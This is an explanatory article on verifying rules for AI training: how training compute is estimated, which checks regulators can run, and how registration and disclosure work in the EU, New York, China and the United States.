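# Registration, disclosure and technical verification of rules on AI training

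## What training rules require and what checking them involves

Governments have begun to set rules on how companies may train large AI models, and researchers have proposed treaties under which states would hold one another to similar rules. Some rules oblige a developer to tell a public authority about a new model, and others would limit the size of a training run. Outsiders have trouble seeing whether a developer complies, because the model, the training data and the chips are in private buildings and the developer has commercial reasons to keep them there. AI verification is the study of how to check compliance despite these obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, found only a handful of papers devoted to the field between 2023 and 2025. Demand for verification has since grown. Leading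 figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment.

### Models, training and chips

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into short pieces called tokens, measures how far the network's prediction is from the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives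 the model its general knowledge. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. Developers normally use them to resume a run after a crash. A series of checkpoints also records how the model was produced, and a verifier can test that record by replay, which means re-running part of the training to see whether it gives the recorded result.

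After training, a model's weights stay fixed, and running the model to produce answers is called inference. Developers can use the same chips for training and inference. These are graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and are connected by the thousands in data centres. Nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its owner is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers also use inference during training runs to generate some of the training data, which makes the two activities harder to separate.

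### Estimating training compute

Several legislators have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into a model, as the sign of which models deserve attention. For the common type of language model a simple estimate exists:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained the factor of six by counting operations. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for research on how models scale, keeps the factor but adds a term for the length of text that the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues had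 left that term out because it is small when the network is wide and the text is short.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, two thresholds that legislators have used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports similar figures for Meta's largest model at the time, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same amount the formula gives. Runs of this size are no longer at the frontier. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the expert report.

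"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula usually counts only these active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. If the model in the example had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. A verifier who knew the model's total size but not its design could overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

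A second method calculates the same number from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak operations per second, and the average share of that peak achieved. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, describes both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In one of its examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 400-billion-parameter run would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for twelve weeks. Because the first method relies on the model's design and the second on hardware use, a verifier with information on both can check one result against the other.

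Neither route gives an exact figure. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was slightly over 10^25. The total also depends on which compute counts under the guidelines. A developer should include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one (distillation). Some of the most useful shortcuts to a capable model therefore add little to its declared compute.

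### Kinds of rule

Rules on training differ in what they demand of the developer, and with that in what a verifier has to find out.

| Rule | Example | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the regulator about any model above a compute threshold | That the notice is accurate, and that no other model needed one |
| Publish | Release a model's training compute or its test results | That the published figures belong to the model in question |
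| Test before release | Measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon before deploying it widely | That the tests took place, on the same model that customers receive |
| Stay below a limit | Keep every training run under a fixed number of FLOP | The true size of each run, and that nobody has split one run into several |
| Do not train | Use the chips at a site only to serve existing models | That no training happened there at all |

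Some places already require developers to notify authorities by law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties on developers of the most capable models include notifying the Commission when they are developing one. Caps and bans on training appear mainly in proposals for international agreements, such as the FLOP limit that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses as an example. Baker and colleagues argue that, though these rules differ, checking most of them poses much the same problem of identifying which models, data and code the developer used, so that someone can run the relevant test on them.

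They also separate that problem from whether the rule is a good one. A verifier might confirm that a model stayed under a FLOP limit even though the model still had the dangerous ability the limit was meant to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, since the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

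Registration puts a company, model or data centre on an authority's list. Disclosure gives information about it to the authority alone or to the public. Whoever receives a registration or disclosure has only the developer's word that it is accurate, and verification gives them further reason to believe or doubt it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the term for any process or tool that raises one party's confidence in another's compliance, usually because it would reveal a breach. Enforcement is the response to a breach, and is often the work of a different body. In nuclear arms control, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections, but its main response to an apparent violation is to report it to the UN Security Council.

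Most existing law requires only registration and disclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared thresholds in several jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all relied on figures reported by developers. None of the jurisdictions had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure was accurate or that the developer had reported every relevant run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also says that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

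### Correctness and completeness

Researchers use two terms from computer security, prover and verifier, for the parties to a check. The prover makes a claim about its models or chips and must show that it is true, and the verifier checks the claim. A company can be the prover and a regulator the verifier. Under a treaty, each state would be both, and would also be responsible for the companies on its territory. A useful method has to work even if the prover is dishonest.

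Suppose a developer declares only the 3.6 × 10^25 run from the example. The verifier must establish that the declaration is correct, meaning that the run took place as described, with the stated numbers of parameters and tokens, and that it is complete, meaning that the developer did not also train a larger model and leave it out.

Baker and colleagues divide the work further into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared work happened as claimed and that it obeyed the rule. The second check is needed because a developer might openly declare training on prohibited biological data and hope that nobody looks closely. To check that nothing was left undeclared, the verifier must also account for all use of the data centres it knows about and rule out the existence of large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it does not know about.

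Completeness is usually harder to prove because it requires showing that no undeclared run exists. A prover can hand over checkpoints, code and data for the verifier to test whether a declared run is genuine, but has nothing comparable to show that there were no others. The verifier instead has to put a bound on everything the prover could have done. The main proposal for this is compute accounting, which compares all available chip-hours with declared workloads to find any that are unexplained. Chips suit this purpose better than other ingredients of AI because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms fit into very little space. Chip supply is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

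Technical proposals often address only part of the verification problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes a device that would capture the data traffic of a cluster of chips as evidence of what its operator ran there. The paper explicitly excludes the problem of chips at locations unknown to the verifier. That gap may be tolerable for a duty to report, but it could make a ban on training unworkable.

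Verification is only as strong as its weakest check, because a determined violator will choose the breach least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a false declaration, a 95% chance of detecting misused chips in a known data centre, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The violator will build the hidden one, and improving the other two checks will not raise the 20% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb with known exceptions. A hidden data centre may cost far more than a false declaration, so the violator might choose the false declaration despite the higher risk of being caught. A violator could also combine several breaches, each too small to be detected, into a large one. To guard against this, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

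Some claims, such as "We trained nothing else," require all four tasks to check. For a positive claim, such as that a particular model passed a particular test, the verifier can largely do without a census of the world's chips.

### Commitments and digital signatures

Both halves of a check depend on records, and a prover who fears an inspection has a reason to rewrite them. Cryptography offers a defence that takes little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string, so it works as a fingerprint of the file.

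A prover can use a cryptographic hash function to commit to its training records without revealing them. During training, it hashes each checkpoint and log file and gives the verifier only the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the weights. Months later, the verifier can ask for a particular checkpoint and hash it again. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the commitment. For a short or guessable item, such as a single compute figure, the prover adds a long random number before hashing so that the verifier cannot find the figure by hashing every plausible value.

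Commitments show when a record took its present form, and digital signatures show who issued it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder signed that exact record.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) combines hashes and signatures in a prototype. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the training and issues a signed list of the inputs and outputs, with hashes recorded during the process. A verifier can later check the signatures and compare the hashes with the files. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from training a large language model. Verifiers must also trust the platform, since anyone who controlled the signing key could sign a false record. Neither hashes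 nor signatures can show that a record is true, because a prover can commit to an invented log and sign it. They do stop the prover from changing the log without detection after learning what the verifier will ask.

### How far a random sample goes

A large training run leaves millions of records, far more than a verifier can examine, so many schemes check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier draws k of them, each draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true one. The chance that all k do so is (1 − f)^k, and the chance of catching at least one false record is

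1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 draws work about as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand. The prover must commit to all the records before the verifier draws the sample. Otherwise, the prover could repair only the records that were drawn.

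The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it draws. If the test catches only half of the false records drawn, the 95% falls to about 78%. A test that wrongly flags 1% of true records will also produce, on average, three false alarms in 300 draws from an entirely honest prover.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single false record. If one record in a million is false, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it, and a verifier who wanted a 95% chance would have to examine 95% of the records. A large secret run is easier to catch by sampling chip-hours, because it takes up many of them. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. A secret run of 20 million chip-hours, the size of the example above, would make up about 2.3% of them, and a random sample of 300 chip-hours would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one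 from that run. A job on eight chips for one day would appear in fewer than one such sample in ten thousand. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their analysis to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and warn that sampling methods may not be able to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

Sampling has another limit that increasing k does not remove. The verifier draws only from the records the prover has supplied, so it cannot select a run that was never recorded or whose record is kept in another building.

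### What inspection can expose

All the checks described so far become easier when the verifier can see more, but the most useful information is also what the prover most wants to keep secret. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model without paying to train it, and 400 billion weights at two bytes each take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The training code contains the developer's methods. Inference records contain what customers typed, which may include medical details or business plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that low transparency makes their systems harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study.

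The location or capacity of a data centre can also be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it may reveal other strategic information, and calls the problem a "transparency-security tradeoff". Baker and colleagues consider this the smaller worry, because a list of sites is less directly useful to a competitor than a set of weights, and because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

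Within one jurisdiction, the law can partly protect developers' secrets. The European Commission, for example, has a legal duty to keep confidential the business secrets it obtains while supervising developers. Such a duty restrains officials but does not stop hackers, and it would offer little protection between rival states. Engineers therefore look for ways to let the verifier learn the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. Both sides might guard a small computer cluster into which the prover loads its weights and data, and which outputs only "pass" or "fail". A zero-knowledge proof would aim for a similar result using mathematics alone. Even with a well-guarded cluster, the prover wants to read the verifier's test in advance to be sure that it does not leak secrets, while the verifier wants to keep the test hidden so that the prover cannot prepare for it.

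Many of these confidential methods are unfinished or unproven against a capable state. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical inspections and other forms of wider access can often substitute for the missing technology. This makes verification possible sooner, but it gives inspectors closer access to the prover's weights, methods and customer data.

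## Registering models and developers

Registration demands far less of a developer than inspection does. The resulting list's usefulness to a verifier depends on what triggers a filing, what the filing contains, and what happens to a developer that doesn't file. The European Union asks for notice of individual models, New York registers companies, and China registers services offered to the public. The US government introduced a reporting requirement for training runs in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

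### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market ("providers"). The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

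A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. The two weeks can therefore start before training ends. Companies allocate compute in advance and so know how much a run will use, according to a recital to the Act in the copy kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The 3.6 × 10^25 run in the earlier example would pass 10^25 a little over three weeks into its twelve weeks, but the developer would have known this when it fixed the sizes of the model and the dataset.

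The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), these arguments must concern what the model can do. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

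If a provider sends no notice, the Commission may still designate its model as one with systemic risk once it becomes aware of it. The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for this, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 52 does not set a date for the first list or specify what an entry should contain.

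These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By that description, the office did not use either set to look for models that providers had failed to notify.

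### Companies that modify a model

Many companies adapt models that others trained, and the Act would be unworkable if each of them had to notify the result as a new model. The European Commission's guidelines therefore treat the modifying company as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the compute threshold for that type of model. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise, since the guidelines take 10^23 FLOP as the usual sign of a general-purpose model.

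The rule is easy to apply, but successive modifications can escape it. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, treating that model as the original. The final model has used 2.2 times the compute of the first, yet none of the three has become a provider. The guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

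### New York's register of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's frontier AI law, which uses the same thresholds.

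The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. It has to register only if it is a "large" frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it can cover companies based elsewhere. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

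A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to identify the company and its trading names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. None of these items concerns a model, training run or amount of compute, although the office that receives the statement can ask for more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or someone else takes ownership of the model. It must also pay a share of the cost of supervision.

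Companies file their disclosure statements with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The state attorney general has larger penalties available, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, when a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires. These penalties would seem to cover a missing disclosure statement. When journalists asked how the state would act against companies that did not register, a spokeswoman gave no details, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72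 horas* (2026).

By December 2026, New York had a working registration portal, but no duty was in force yet. DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT had made its first full-time hire only in September, with more staff to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

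The office must publish the names of the companies that have filed. Competitors and journalists know roughly which companies train the largest models, so they could notice if one of those companies had not filed. Because the register does not list models, they could not tell from it whether a company had left one out.

### China's filings

China bases registration on what a service does for the public and sets no compute threshold. Under provisions in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Within ten working days of launch, the company must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator can revoke the filing if the company submitted false material.

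Interim measures of August 2023 extended this system to generative AI services that meet the same description, and added a safety assessment. In practice the provider applies through the provincial office of the CAC and completes the procedure before a public launch. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the provider checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, of which 96% must be acceptable, and tests the model on a sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model completes a lighter registration with the local office.

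The CAC publishes the names of filed services. It counted 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and has added more since. These counts are a poor guide to how many large training runs have taken place in China, because a single model can support several services, and a small model needs a filing if the public can use it to generate text. The measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model that stays in the laboratory needs no filing, whatever its size.

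### The US federal duty and its revocation

For a little over a year, the United States required companies to report on AI training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with possible military uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set other criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had a similar duty.

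In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau of any covered training under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. California and New York later adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

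No federal duty to register a model or report a training run appears to have taken its place by December 2026. The federal government has instead opposed state rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. But an executive order cannot override a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and the final amendments in March 2026, and New York later opened its portal.

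A federal statute could still displace the state laws at once. Under New York's Act, DIGIT may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but the Act has no such arrangement for registration. If a court struck down the registration clause alone, the rest of the Act would stand.

| System | Trigger | Contents of the filing | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
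| EU notification to the Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Evidence that the model meets the condition, and any rebuttal | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| New York registration with DIGIT | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts | By 1 January 2027, then every two years | Portal open, duty not yet in force |
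| China's filing with the CAC | Public service able to influence opinion | Details of the service and algorithm, safety assessment | Before launch for generative AI; within ten working days after launch for other algorithms | In force |
| US reporting to the Department of Commerce | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Training plans, security, holders of weights, test results | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Revoked in January 2025 |

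### Where a compute trigger fails

A compute threshold is useful only while compute is a fair guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms make it a worse guide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The growth of training runs already makes a fixed threshold outdated, and this trend means it also misses models trained with less compute that are as capable as the ones it was written for.

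The EU can change its threshold without new legislation. Article 51, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, requires the Commission to amend it when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. In New York the threshold is part of the statute, so the legislature would have to change it. DIGIT can recommend a change in its annual report, the first of which is due in 2028.

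Reinforcement learning complicates the timing. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to good answers. Both the EU and New York count this compute, so a model can cross a threshold months after pre-training ends. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass 10^25 after a further 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, and its developer would then have to notify the Commission. This compute is harder to estimate from outside because much of it is used to generate attempts, which the six-operations formula does not describe. A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, but this uses inference compute, which no threshold in the table counts.

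Distillation is the way to stay under the compute threshold that takes the least compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 training examples, mostly with its large reasoning model, and used them to fine-tune smaller open models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training passed over them twice, the fine-tuning needed about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used in the smallest modification that would make a company a provider under the Commission's guidelines.

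According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The final text has no such clause, but the omission may matter little because distillation can fall far below that threshold. On the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP takes under 900 chip-hours, which a company could rent for a few thousand dollars. In the EU, Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as keeping smaller variants of a general-purpose model within the general-purpose category. That preserves the basic duties but does not bring the variant into the systemic-risk class, because the developer may leave the parent's training compute out of the count towards 10^25 FLOP.

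When a model is trained on synthetic data, the compute total depends heavily on whether the rule counts the compute used to generate that data. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of 40 billion parameters on that text takes 2.4 × 10^23. A developer who counts both, as the Commission asks developers to do when the synthetic data is private, reports more than four times as much as one who counts the training alone. New York's definition does not mention synthetic data, so two developers could do identical work and report different totals in good faith.

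A trigger can also miss a model because the developer uses it only internally. The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that only helps engineers design its successor meets that test. New York's definition covers models that a company merely develops or operates in the state. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to DIGIT, under current guidance within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

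### Compute, capability and company size

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not for deciding what their developers must then do. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The estimate is cheap, and because large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators are likely to set a bad threshold.

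Her objection is strongest where crossing the threshold brings heavy duties. If the only duty is registration, an unnecessary filing means a company fills out a few forms, so an authority can set the threshold low and accept many uninteresting entries. It still needs a way to reach models below the threshold. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest, and the Commission can also apply the same duties to models below that figure.

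The rules are ultimately about capability, and a trigger based on it would apply however a developer had achieved it, including to a distilled model that a compute count would miss. But no one could tell whether a developer had to file until it had trained the model, and the answer would depend on which tests were used and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that wanted to avoid filing could test carelessly. Capability therefore works better as a ground for designation by an authority with its own evaluators than as a threshold that companies apply to themselves.

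*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company itself, with a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. A company would not fall below the threshold just because it found a cheaper way to train one model, and its duties would extend to models it does not release. New York's revenue test only partly follows this approach, because a company must also exceed the compute threshold. The test also measures sales rather than spending, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to register.

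Revenue and spending are easier to verify than compute because they appear in accounts that financial auditors already examine, whereas a compute total comes from the developer's own records. A register of companies also gives the authority a named person to question about models that fell below every threshold. New York's form requires three such people.

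## What developers must disclose

Registration gives an authority names and contacts. The facts a verifier needs about training come from separate disclosure rules, which require different information for different audiences. In the EU, regulators can ask for a model's training compute, energy use and data sources. Companies that build on the model receive some of this information, and the public gets a summary of the training data. California and New York require developers to publish much more about how they manage catastrophic risks. Apart from a California law on training data, neither state requires developers to publish anything about how they trained their models.

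| Fact | EU regulators | Companies building on the model (EU) | Public in the EU | Public in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | On request | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Number of parameters | On request | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Energy | On request, measured or estimated | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Data sources | Type, origin, amount and selection, on request | Type, origin and curation | Summary on an official template | Summary, in California only |
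| Tests | Results, on request | Enough to understand abilities and limits | No duty | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Safeguards | On request, for models with systemic risk | Acceptable-use policy | No duty | Published safety framework |
| Incidents | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | No duty | No duty | Anonymised yearly summary from the state |

### The regulator's file

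Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Annex XI of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, sets the minimum contents. The documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the compute and time used for training, and the energy consumed. It must also describe where the data came from, how much there was and how it was filtered. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods and results, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

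A regulator can check these items against each other. The 400-billion-parameter run in the earlier example took about 20 million chip-hours. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of servers and cooling, so the run would have used roughly 28 gigawatt-hours. If the provider reported 5 gigawatt-hours, the regulator would have good reason to ask why. But Annex XI allows a provider that does not know its energy use to estimate it from compute, and such an estimate will automatically match the compute figure. The amount of data can be just as unhelpful for checking compute, because a "data point" could be a whole document, while the six-operations formula needs the number of tokens. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods that would make such documentation "comparable and verifiable".

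A developer has to keep this file only for models it puts on the market, so even a perfectly consistent file can't show whether it has also trained models it never released.

Many large developers meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a form with fields for compute, training time, energy and data. Each entry is marked as being for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Under Article 53, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must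 show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information and the model poses no systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of their training data.

### What companies building on a model learn

A company that puts someone else's model into its own product needs to know what the model can do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles the company to be told the number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include training compute, energy or the amount of data. Without the amount of data, the company cannot work out the compute itself.

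Annex XII does not require the original developer to disclose its training compute, which affects how the one-third rule on modified models applies. A company that modifies a model may have to use the fallback cutoff in the Commission's guidelines instead. For a very large original model, that cutoff is far lower than a third of the compute actually used to train it. California's and New York's frontier AI laws create no separate duty towards companies that build on a model.

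### What the public can read

The EU's public summary must follow a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form in three parts. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model. In the second, it lists its data sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

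The template is meant to help authors and others enforce their rights, so it is of little use for checking training compute. Developers report only whether their text data contained fewer than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the middle range would fit any training compute between 2.4 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a comparable summary, whatever the size of the model or company. Developers must list the sources or owners of their datasets and the approximate number of data points. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the datasets were bought or licensed, when the data were collected, and whether synthetic data were used. The law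 has no penalty clause of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

California's better-known law, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York later adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, how they protect its weights, and how they use outside evaluators.

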